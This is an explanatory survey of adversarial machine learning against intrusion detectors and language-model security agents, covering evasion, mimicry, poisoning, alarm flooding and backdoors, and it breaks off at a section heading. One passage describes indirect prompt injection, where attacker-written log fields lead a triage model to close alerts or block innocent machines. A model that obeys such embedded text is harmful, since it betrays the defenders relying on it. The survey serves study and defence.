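# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detection and AI security agents

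## How machine-learning detectors and security agents work, and what an attacker can influence

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of attack and raises alerts. Larger organisations run several and send the alerts to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that investigate them and respond. Many detectors use machine learning, relying on patterns learned from past activity as well as rules written by people. Since about 2023 some SOCs have added language models, which read alerts and logs, write reports and in some cases take defensive action.

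All of these systems depend on telemetry, meaning the logs, network records and other traces that security tools collect. An attacker unavoidably produces some of it. For example, someone breaking into a web server has to send it requests, which end up in the records the defender checks for break-ins. The attacker therefore has some influence over the detector, any model that reads its alerts, and sometimes the data later used to train the detector. Research on attacks that exploit this influence is called adversarial machine learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, about a decade before the better-known attacks on image recognition.

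### Kinds of detector

Signature detection uses patterns written in advance to describe known attacks, and the IDS raises an alert when activity matches one. It misses attacks that have no pattern yet. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user, a computer or a network and flags departures from it. It can catch a new attack or a stolen account behaving oddly, but it will also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as an accountant working late once a year. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) noted that an attacker might also teach such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Supervised classifiers combine features of both approaches. They learn from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, then sort new activity into those classes.

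Detectors also differ in where they run. A network detector reads traffic passing a point on the network, but encryption hides much of the content. A host detector monitors activity on one computer, such as which programs start and which files they change. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues matched four years of network alerts from one SOC against its records of successful break-ins. The network alerts provided no way to detect 4 of the 11 break-ins.

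### One web request, from packet to containment

When a computer requests a page from a company's public web server, it sends packets containing the addresses and ports of both machines and the text of the request. That text includes the page wanted, the name of the site, any cookies, and a "user agent", a line that gives the name and version of the browser. Whoever controls the sending computer chooses nearly all of this and can falsify the user agent. The return address is harder to fake because the sender needs to receive the server's reply, but it may belong to a machine that the attacker has rented or hijacked.

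A defender's network sensor copies packets and groups those from the same conversation into a flow. It then computes numerical features of the flow, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and the average time between packets. The server's replies partly determine these numbers, but the client decides when to send, how much to send and what to request, so an attacker who controls the client can influence almost all of them.

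The sensor also keeps some of the text. For each web request, the open-source IDS Suricata can record the hostname, the URL, the user agent, the cookie and the type of data returned, according to *Eve JSON Format*, the manual page for its log output. The client supplies the text in most of those fields.

Next, the detector turns the features into a score and compares it with a threshold. Engineers choose the model and set the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent activity. Engineers have less control over the training data, which usually consists of earlier traffic, including whatever outsiders sent.

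When the score crosses the threshold, the IDS writes an alert. A sample alert in Suricata's manual comes from a signature rule, but an alert from a learned detector carries much the same information. The sample lists the source and destination addresses and ports, the rule's name, a category ("Potentially Bad Traffic"), a severity of 2, and the word "allowed", meaning that the sensor let the traffic through. The rule's author wrote the name, category and severity, while the addresses came from the packets. An identifier links the alert to other records of the same flow, and an investigator who follows it soon reaches text that the client wrote.

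The alert then goes into a central log store, commonly a SIEM (security information and event management) system, along with the web server's own log of the request and records from other machines. Outsiders' text in logs is an old problem. Red Hat, a software company, describes one example in *CVE-2001-1556*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Apache web server wrote information from clients into its log files without filtering out control characters, so a remote attacker could hide requests or fake their source when an administrator viewed the log with ordinary command-line tools. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-47252* describes a similar flaw in Apache's encryption module more than two decades later. Red Hat rated it moderate because it affected only log integrity.

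Log integrity, in the strict sense, means that nobody alters a record after the system writes it. A log store can meet that standard and still hold an attacker's sentence word for word. Filtering control characters does not help much either, because an ordinary English sentence contains none.

The step after storage is triage, which means deciding which alerts are false alarms and which need investigation. When a SOC uses a language model for triage, software combines the alert, the linked records and the defender's instructions into a single text and asks the model for a verdict. The defender wrote the instructions, a vendor may have written the rule name, and someone unknown on the internet wrote the URL and the user agent. Markers can label each part, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat the marked data only as evidence and not as instructions.

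Designs differ in what they do with the verdict. An advisory model gives its summary and recommendation to an analyst, who decides. A security agent is a language model with tools. It can query the log store, look up an address and, if the SOC permits it, take a containment action. Containment actions limit an attack, for example by isolating a computer or blocking an address. The distinction between advising and acting is not always clear. A model that closes the alerts it judges harmless cannot block anything, but in a busy SOC probably nobody will look at those alerts again.

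Automatic containment is older than language models. Since 2020, the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois has used a router that automatically blocks addresses linked to certain alerts in real time. However, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports, from interviews with 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, that most centres want to avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. One analyst, whose firm monitors other companies' networks, said the firm had no authority to shut down communications. When a block is automatic, the defender's software issues it but takes the address from the traffic.

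### The base-rate problem

SOCs have good reason to want a machine to triage alerts, largely because even an accurate detector can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate) raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so only about 9% of its alerts are real.

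The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, which is 0.0001 in the example. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones so heavily that the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one true alert and raises that share from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value raises it to about 50%.

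Axelsson made the argument for a smaller installation, with a few tens of workstations, 1,000,000 audit records a day, two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, and a single security officer with other duties. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the figure falls to 58%. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it is around 2%. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, as was the operator's tolerance for false alarms. No one had tested that tolerance experimentally in intrusion detection, so Axelsson borrowed from studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

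Of the 20 practitioners who answered a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and said the team still has to look at them. The result is alert fatigue, in which people who spend their days dismissing alerts get worse at noticing the one that matters. The standard example is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed detection tool detected the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alert on, but the team in Minneapolis ignored it. Target's staff had also turned off the feature that could have deleted the malicious file automatically.

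Most of the 99% were not detector mistakes. When interviewers pressed them, analysts distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where the rule matches what it was written to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One SOC had a furniture-trade customer with a product whose name is also a database command. Every sale triggered a database-attack alert, and the SOC could not switch the rule off because real attacks contain the same words.

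Yang and colleagues analysed about 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 in a SOC with nine members, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. The data comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the percentages may not carry over to a bank. Still, benign triggers should exist everywhere, and a more accurate detector will not remove them, because the detector worked correctly. Telling them apart from attacks requires knowledge of the organisation. Analysts in the interviews described a surge in traffic that came from a security tool nobody had told them about, and suspicious connections to another company that their customer had just bought.

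That kind of knowledge sits in change notices, asset lists and old tickets, most of it in prose, so language models seem well suited to triage. They could also save a lot of time. At ten minutes per alert (an assumed but plausible figure), one person would need 183 hours to review the 1,099 alerts in the example, which come from a single day's traffic. If a model correctly dismisses 95% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones, the queue shrinks to about 144 alerts, of which 94 are real. That reduction is attractive, but the model also dismisses five real attacks, and an attacker would want theirs to be among them.

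### What an attacker can try

The current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts them by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Four attacks matter most for security monitoring.

Evasion means changing an attack so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. The attacker needs control over the detector's input at the time of detection, but does not have to tamper with the detector. Anyone who sends traffic has some control over that input.

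Poisoning means corrupting the data a detector learns from. The attacker may want to make the detector useless in general, make it miss one particular thing, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that makes the detector misclassify any later input containing it. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also control that later input. NIST distinguishes attackers who control the labels on the training examples from those who do not. This distinction matters much less for an anomaly detector that retrains on recent traffic, because nobody labels the traffic and the detector treats most of it as normal.

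Indirect prompt injection places text in data that a language model will read, in order to change what the model concludes or does. The attacker might want the model to close an alert, attribute an attack to the wrong machine in a report, or take containment action against an uninvolved machine. The attacker only needs to be able to fill in a field that later reaches the model, and doesn't need an account on the defender's system. Tekeste and colleagues describe a broader shift from small numerical changes to a model's input towards manipulation through the input's content.

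The last of the four is to provoke false alarms on purpose. The nearest category in NIST's taxonomy is "availability breakdown", an attack that keeps others from getting timely and reliable service. In a SOC, the scarce service is analysts' attention. In the worked example, another 1,000 false alerts would cut the share of real ones from 9% to under 5%. An attacker may want to bury a real intrusion, wear down the staff's trust in a rule, or, where containment is automatic, make the defender block its own customers. The attacker only needs to be able to send activity that the detector will flag. The idea is decades older than intrusion detection software. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an electronic alarm during a building's normal hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Flooding a SOC doesn't take special effort, either. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed,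 the intruder's attempts to log in to outside machines from a captured database server set off 1,069 alerts of the same type.

### How much the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want. Researchers distinguish between white-box and black-box attackers based on their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real intruders know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attackers is to see how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the results, which may be numerical scores or only final decisions. According to NIST, recent methods can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can also train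 a substitute model, work out an attack on it, and hope the attack transfers to the real target.

Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge of a detector. They are commonly assumed to know which features it computes and to have data similar to its training set. NIST singles out cybersecurity as a field where knowing the features matters.

An IDS is hard to probe with queries because its alerts go to the defender. An outsider may learn only whether the connection still works. An adaptive attacker is one who knows of the defence, or observes its verdicts, and adjusts the attack in response. Automatic blocking makes adapting easier because every block gives the sender some information about what the detector flags.

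### Feature space and problem space

A detector classifies a list of numbers computed from a web request, not the request itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this difference. The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs or traffic, and a mapping φ takes each object z to a list of numbers x = φ(z) in the feature space.

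In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature vector x that makes the classifier put x + δ in the class the attacker wants. For a detector with two classes, the attacker tries to minimise the score for "attack" minus the score for "harmless", and succeeds once the difference drops below zero. If the model is differentiable, the gradient of this difference gives the direction in which to change each feature.

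Turning altered features back into traffic is hard, because the attacker can send only packets and φ usually has no inverse. For example, a flow of ten packets with an average gap of two seconds has nine gaps, so it lasts 18 seconds. If a calculation lowers the duration to five seconds but leaves the packet count and average gap unchanged, no traffic can match the result. Changing one feature of real traffic also changes others, so extra bytes in a request may mean extra packets and a longer exchange. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features.

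"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four things that anyone proposing a problem-space attack has to specify: which changes the attacker can make, what the altered object must still do for the attack to work, how it will look plausible to a person who inspects it, and how it will survive any cleaning of the data before it reaches the model. An attack that exists only in feature space may ignore all four, in which case its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on real traffic.

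An attacker can control the input much more directly when the target is a language model that reads logs. The model converts text into numbers internally, but an attacker who wants a certain sentence to reach it can simply write that sentence. Length limits and filters may still cut it up on the way. The text must also look plausible, at least where a person reads the same log, because a sentence meant for a machine looks odd in a field that should hold a browser name.

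## The first anomaly detectors and the first evasion attacks, 1987 to 2010

Anomaly detection began with the belief that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally. Denning (1987) stated this hypothesis in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* and concluded that a defender can find break-ins by looking for abnormal use. Someone guessing passwords, for instance, causes a burst of failed logins.

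Denning's design uses the computer's audit records to build profiles, each describing how a user or program normally behaves on one measure, such as failed logins per hour or processor time per session. One proposed test computes the mean m and standard deviation s of past values and flags anything outside m ± d × s, where the defender chooses d. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees that at most 1/d² of values fall outside that range. With d = 4, at most 6.25% of normal values raise an alarm, and usually far fewer do. The bound applies only to normal values, so it doesn't limit how many attacks fall inside the range.

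Denning already saw two ways to evade the model. A person might change their behaviour gradually so that the profile adapts to it, or use low-level features of the system that nobody monitors because the records would be too large. Denning still expected the approach to catch most intrusions.

### Profiling programs instead of people

Most early work profiled users, whose habits change. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) instead profiled programs, which behave more regularly. The researchers based their approach on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Their detector recorded the order of a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. It ignored the details of each call, such as which file the program opened.

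The detector slides a short window along a normal run of the program and records in a database which calls follow each call, and at what distance. It then checks new runs for pairs that are not in the database. If each call is compared with the next k calls, a run of L calls contains k × (L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. In the paper's example, L is 8 and k is 3, which gives 18 pairs. Changing one call in the middle creates 4 pairs that are not in the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

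Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent it 112 artificial messages chosen to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against sendmail's database, while successful attacks on sendmail had rates between 0.3% and 4.2%.

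These results are good evidence that programs have a stable profile, but weaker evidence that a detector could tell attacks from accidents. A harmless fault, in which two mailboxes forward messages to each other endlessly, had a mismatch rate of 1.8%, well above that of the least visible attack. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the mail loop. The experiment also did not measure false alarms on ordinary mail. Sendmail had no mismatches against its own database only because the experimenters had added every mismatch from normal messages to that database.

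Forrest and colleagues said that their method required a program's system calls to be locally consistent in normal operation, and the exploitation of a flaw to produce some unusual short sequences. They were optimistic about the second requirement, reasoning that an intruder's code running inside a program would probably make calls in an unfamiliar order. They expected to miss some attacks, including an intruder using someone else's account. However, all the attacks they ran were existing ones, written by people who had no reason to care about the order of their system calls.

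### When the monitor and the target disagree

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) was the first widely known demonstration that an attacker could deliberately defeat an IDS. Its attacks targeted network detectors and did not depend on what those detectors treated as normal. A network IDS works with copies of packets, so it has to predict what the receiving computer will do with the originals. That computer might run out of memory and drop a packet, or its operating system might accept a damaged packet that others would reject.

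An attacker can exploit the difference in two ways. If the IDS accepts a packet that the target discards, the IDS reads data that the target never processes. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. They used "evasion" narrowly for the reverse case, where the target accepts a packet that the IDS rejects. In both cases, the target receives a working attack while the IDS reassembles a different message that doesn't match its signature.

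Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial systems with 27 short exchanges, each imitating an attack on a web server that all four systems could recognise. A real computer received the same packets as a control. None of the four recognised the attack when the sender split its packets into fragments, a standard feature of internet traffic. They had to skip several tests on one product because they had limited access to it, but they found that a skilled attacker could completely evade every system they examined.

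These products matched signatures and did not learn, but a learned detector that uses the same packet copies has the same problem, because the misreading happens before it computes any features. Many of the flaws were minor and easy to fix. Others had no obvious solution unless the IDS had a second source of information about which packets the target had accepted. An IDS can flag the strange traffic needed for such an attack as suspicious, but it cannot tell what the attack is.

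### Forged attacks and alarm floods

Ptacek and Newsham also described how an attacker could use an IDS against its owner. Several of the systems they tested could automatically block an address after an alert, a feature vendors advertised heavily. But a sender can put a false return address on a packet, and some attacks need no reply. An attacker could forge an attack that seemed to come from an important machine, such as a server that translates site names into addresses, and the IDS would block that machine. They advised operators never to react automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. They also suggested a list of addresses that the IDS must never block, which none of the tested products seemed to offer. However, an attacker who can impersonate a machine on the list becomes immune to blocking.

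A cruder use of forged attacks is to overwhelm staff with alerts. In 2001, two freely available tools, Stick and Snot, automated this against Snort, an open-source IDS. Snort's signatures were public, so attackers could see what traffic would trigger an alert. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called the weakness "squealing" and pointed out that an attacker could use it to get staff to disable a particular rule, then carry out the attack that rule detects.

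The tools mostly sent isolated packets that did not belong to any real connection. One of the 1998 tests had checked for this weakness, and two of the four products reported an attack over a connection that had never been opened. Snort's developers responded by making it track connections so that it could ignore such packets. This made flooding harder but did not stop it, since an attacker can open real connections and some protocols don't use connections.

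### Mimicry

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) challenged the assumption that attacks look abnormal. In a mimicry attack, the attacker changes the harmful activity until it fits the detector's profile of normal behaviour.

Let A be the set of system-call sequences that the detector accepts without a mismatch, and M the set of sequences that would achieve the attacker's aim. An entirely undetected attack exists exactly when A and M overlap. M is very large because nearly every system call can serve as harmless padding between the calls the attack needs. A is also larger than it looks because the detector ignores arguments, so it cannot distinguish opening a program's own library from opening the password file. Wagner and Soto represented both sets as finite-state machines, which are mathematical models of a process that moves between a limited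 number of states. A computer can check whether two such machines accept any of the same sequences, and here the check took less than a second.

Wagner and Soto tested pH, a descendant of the system from Forrest's group, because it was the only detector they could find with working source code. pH delays each call from a suspicious program by 2^m time units, where m is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches cause a delay of 1,024 units. They trained it on two days of file downloads from an FTP server, a program for transferring files, and confirmed that it detected an off-the-shelf attack on that server.

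Their first search for an undetected version of the attack failed because three of its system calls could not be reached along any path through the database of normal behavior. They then rewrote the attack without those calls, so that it made one harmful change to the system instead of opening an interactive session. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence produced no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

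Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they never built the modified attack or ran it against a machine protected by pH. They only checked the sequence with stide, a related detector with stricter matching, using the same training data. They also tested only one attack on one program. In their view, the work showed that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

The attacker also needed considerable knowledge and some luck. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, can take over the program without making any suspicious calls, and can predict most of the normal database. They defended the last assumption by arguing that machines with the same software and settings should have similar databases, so an attacker could study a few and keep what they have in common. Forrest and colleagues had instead expected local differences to give each site its own profile, which would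 keep an attack that worked at one site from working everywhere. Neither group measured how much the databases differ between sites, and Wagner and Soto listed this among the gaps in their work.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Wagner and Soto, they used different methods and gave compelling experimental evidence that attackers can make a host detector miss an attack. This is possible because the detector uses a fixed window. Suppose it compares two calls at a time and has seen A followed by B in one normal run and B followed by C in another. It will accept A, B, C, even if no normal run contained that sequence. A longer window would catch this sequence, but the same problem remains for sequences longer than the new window.

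Wagner and Soto recommended monitoring the arguments of system calls and the errors they return, and keeping the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. A smaller database accepts fewer disguised attacks but also rejects more legitimate activity, and false alarms were already the main complaint about anomaly detectors. The idea of mimicry has outlasted system-call detectors, and researchers have since applied it to detectors that examine graphs linking a computer's programs and files.

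### Matching the bytes in network traffic

Network detectors had an equivalent of the system-call profile. PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo published in 2004, learned how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length sent to a given service. For a new packet it computes

score = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| ÷ (sᵢ + α)

where xᵢ is the frequency of byte value i in the packet, mᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in training, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the packet has an unusual mix of bytes. Requests to a web server consist mostly of ordinary text, so a packet full of machine code should stand out.

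Attackers already had tools that re-encoded an attack differently each time, so that no fixed signature would match. On their own, these tools did not seem to threaten PAYL, because varying an attack does not make it look normal. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) presented a type of mimicry that adjusts each variant so that its byte statistics match the normal profile, and showed in a case study with PAYL that such attacks are feasible. The attacker needs to know how the detector works and to have a sample of the target's normal traffic. This is a serious requirement for an outsider, but much less of one for someone who already controls a machine on the network.

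Each attack in the case study was engineered for one detector. Fogla and Lee, in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (2006), asked whether a program could produce the disguise automatically for any given detector and attack. They proved that finding the best possible match to the normal profile is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. However, an attacker needs only a match that scores below the alarm threshold. Fogla and Lee also showed that general-purpose solvers, which often do well on such problems in practice, can find near-optimal matches.

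### A taxonomy of attacks on learning systems

By 2006 there were enough of these attacks to need sorting. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy with an IDS as its running example. It asks three things about an attack:

- **Influence.** A causative attack poisons the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished detector.
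- **Security violation.** An integrity attack makes the detector miss intrusions. An availability attack causes so many errors, false alarms as well as misses, that the detector becomes effectively unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular intrusion, person or service. An indiscriminate attacker is satisfied with any suitable error. Barreno and colleagues treat this as a continuous scale.

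The attacks described so far fit into it as follows.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and evasion (Ptacek and Newsham) | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| Forged attack that gets a chosen address blocked (Ptacek and Newsham) | Exploratory | Availability | Targeted |
| Alarm flooding (Stick and Snot) | Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate |
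| System-call mimicry (Wagner and Soto) | Exploratory | Integrity | Mostly targeted |
| Blinding a host detector (Tan and colleagues) | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| Byte-statistics blending (Fogla and colleagues) | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| Gradual change of behaviour (Denning) | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |

Some of these attacks fit the taxonomy badly. Wagner and Soto started with one attack but changed its goal when the original proved impossible to hide, which puts their work between the two ends of the specificity scale. The attacks from 1998 and 2001 targeted systems that did not use machine learning, so they belong in the table only by analogy. Barreno and colleagues also set aside the step that turns network events into input for the learner, which is the step that insertion and evasion attacks exploit. A defender who worked only from the taxonomy could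 overlook those attacks.

Only the last row involves training data, and Denning raised that possibility but did not test it. Barreno and colleagues paid much more attention to such attacks, noting that a detector which keeps learning from live traffic gives an attacker the chance to shape it slowly.

They suggested defending against exploratory attacks mainly by hiding information from the attacker, and also by adding some randomness to the detector's decisions when those attacks were targeted. They called their ideas on defence speculative and had doubts about secrecy in particular. They assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and pointed out that an attacker who can see a detector's responses might need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the rest. Randomisation also increases the detector's ordinary error rate.

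### Why few sites used learned detectors

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that sites rarely used machine learning to detect network intrusions, despite a great deal of academic research. They asked why it had succeeded in other fields, such as product recommendation and spam filtering, and gave evasion only a minor role in explaining the slow uptake in intrusion detection.

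Their main answer was that the task is different. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to those it has seen than at finding new ones, which anomaly detection requires. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in, for example, book recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can cause serious damage. Network traffic varies so much, even within one site, that a stable picture of "normal" may be hard to find. They also described a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual activity and telling the operator whether it is harmful. Finally, researchers lacked good test data, because the standard public datasets were about a decade old and privacy concerns kept organisations from sharing new ones.

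Sommer and Paxson discussed attackers who adapt as part of this last difficulty, evaluation. They agreed that evasion is, in theory, what most clearly separates intrusion detection from other uses of machine learning, but thought it mattered less in practice than people might expect. Exploiting a particular learned detector takes effort, time and expertise, and most attackers at the time broke into whatever vulnerable machines they could find rather than pursuing a specific victim. They therefore considered the risk of a sophisticated evasion attack small for many sites, and thought researchers would do better to solve the other problems first. This judgement assumed a particular threat model, and they told designers to consider how much evasion matters for the site they want to protect.

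This argument's weak point is its assumption that each attacker has to do all the work of evasion. The attack script that Wagner and Soto picked more or less at random already included steps to escape a common but weak protection, and they found the same code in scripts for unrelated flaws. Once somebody has worked out an evasion, others can copy it without understanding it. But they have little reason to do so until many targets use the defence, and in 2010 few sites ran a learned detector.

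## Corrupting what detectors learn from, 2006 to 2026

Sommer and Paxson listed the instability of network traffic as one reason anomaly detection is hard. When a company installs new software, moves its nightly backups or merges with another firm, unfamiliar activity becomes routine, and a detector trained on last year's traffic may flag all of it. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the detector on recent data. In much of the research on backbone networks, this happens every week.

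Recent training data includes whatever outsiders sent. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new examples. Defenders often collect malware for training from web repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks. If the detector learns from live traffic, an attacker can supply examples by sending traffic.

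Most research on poisoning concerns attackers who want a detector to miss something later, but some attackers want it to raise false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an "allergy attack" by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote its own blocking rules. The attacking machine first behaved as if it were infected, so that Autograph would study its traffic. It then sent packets resembling legitimate requests for a particular resource, and Autograph learned to block those requests. A third kind of attacker plants a backdoor, which stays inactive until an input contains its trigger.

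These attacks also differ in how soon a defender is likely to notice them. Staff see a flood of false alarms at once. They discover a higher miss rate only if somebody tests the detector with known attacks, and even those tests can miss a backdoor because the test attacks don't contain the trigger.

### Misleading automatic signature generators

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could write signatures for them, so researchers built systems that derived signatures automatically. One such system, Polygraph, sorted network flows into a suspicious pool and a harmless pool, then looked for strings of bytes typical of the suspicious one. It was designed to catch worms that disguise each copy differently. Even these worms have to keep certain bytes the same, because they need those bytes to exploit the flaw they target.

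Polygraph was designed to tolerate harmless flows that land in the suspicious pool by accident, and reportedly could do so even when they made up 80% of the pool. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, tested noise that an attacker had designed. Their simulated worm sent one or two fake flows with each real infection attempt. The fake flows looked suspicious enough to enter the pool but lacked the bytes that the exploit needs. They shared other strings with the real flows, which steered the generator towards those strings instead.

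Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They trained it on about 100,000 ordinary web requests and five variants of the worm. An attack counted as a full success only if it defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types, which meant that two types missed the worm and the third, a statistical "Bayes" signature, flagged more than 1% of harmless flows. With one fake flow for each real one, or 50% noise, the attack succeeded in 44% of runs in one experiment and 20% in another. With two fake flows for each real one, it succeeded in 62% and 85%. Their summary that 50% noise defeats Polygraph most of the time is too strong for the three types together, although it holds for most of them individually. Deliberately crafted noise still did serious damage at levels below what Polygraph was supposed to withstand.

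Even if a more reliable first filter kept the fake flows out of the pool, an attacker could still corrupt the signature, as Polygraph's designers, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), showed in *Paragraph*. They assumed that every flow in the suspicious pool was the worm and was correctly labelled. The attacker, who wrote the worm, can add features to it that serve no purpose. A learner that looks for what all the samples share will include those features in the signature, and later copies can escape detection by leaving some of them out. Newsome and colleagues called this a red herring attack.

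In the randomised version, the worm has α optional features and each copy includes each feature with probability p. After s samples, an average of α × pˢ features have appeared in every sample and so become part of the signature. A new copy matches only if it contains all of them, which gives an expected miss rate of

F(s) = 1 − p^(α × pˢ)

With 400 optional features and p = 0.995, a signature learned from 100 samples misses 70% of new copies. Hamsa, a newer system, missed 5% under the same conditions because it stops adding features once a signature causes few enough false alarms.

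Newsome and colleagues also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a learner monitoring 1,000 internet addresses. Against a worm that only disguised its copies, the learner needed five samples and stopped the spread after 4,990 infections, about 0.5% of the machines. A worm that dropped one optional feature each time the defenders published a new signature infected 330,000. The simulation favored the defenders, since every new signature reached every machine instantly.

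Bayes signatures resisted red herrings, but Newsome and colleagues found another weakness in them. If the worm includes features of an uncommon type of legitimate request, the learner must either flag those requests, which blocks customers, or miss the worm. Both outcomes help the attacker, and collecting more samples doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

Unlike signature generators, which learn from attacks, anomaly detectors learn from ordinary traffic. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that connect smaller ones. The detector monitors traffic volume on every link for surges such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with more traffic than it can handle.

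Traffic volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds them with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions in which the data varies most. For Abilene, an American research network with 54 link measurements at each point in time, four directions were enough. The detector subtracts the part of each new set of measurements that those directions explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

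An attacker can exploit this reliance on variance by adding irregular traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues called chaff. Chaff increases the variance along its route, and PCA then turns its directions towards that route, so a later flood there leaves a smaller remainder. The attacker needs to control a router or customers' machines where the traffic enters the backbone. In the main scenario, the attacker knows the current traffic volume on that entry link but nothing about the rest of the network.

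The researchers trained the detector on one week of real Abilene traffic with simulated poisoning, and tested it on the next week with simulated floods. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67% of the floods. When the attacker's chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, could raise the figure to 38% with the same amount of chaff. Nobody has such knowledge, but the researchers included this case to estimate the worst case.

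A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so they also tried a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog after the folk tale. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding everything it had flagged. A little chaff got through, the next model tolerated slightly more, and the attacker added more. When the attacker increased traffic on the links by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time. The weekly cleaning removed only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules.

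The Boiling Frog results come from artificial traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that PCA did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argued that stable traffic is an easy case for the detector, which makes its failure there more striking. That is reasonable, but the results do not show how well a slow attack would work amid the changes that make retraining necessary.

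### Why the median helps

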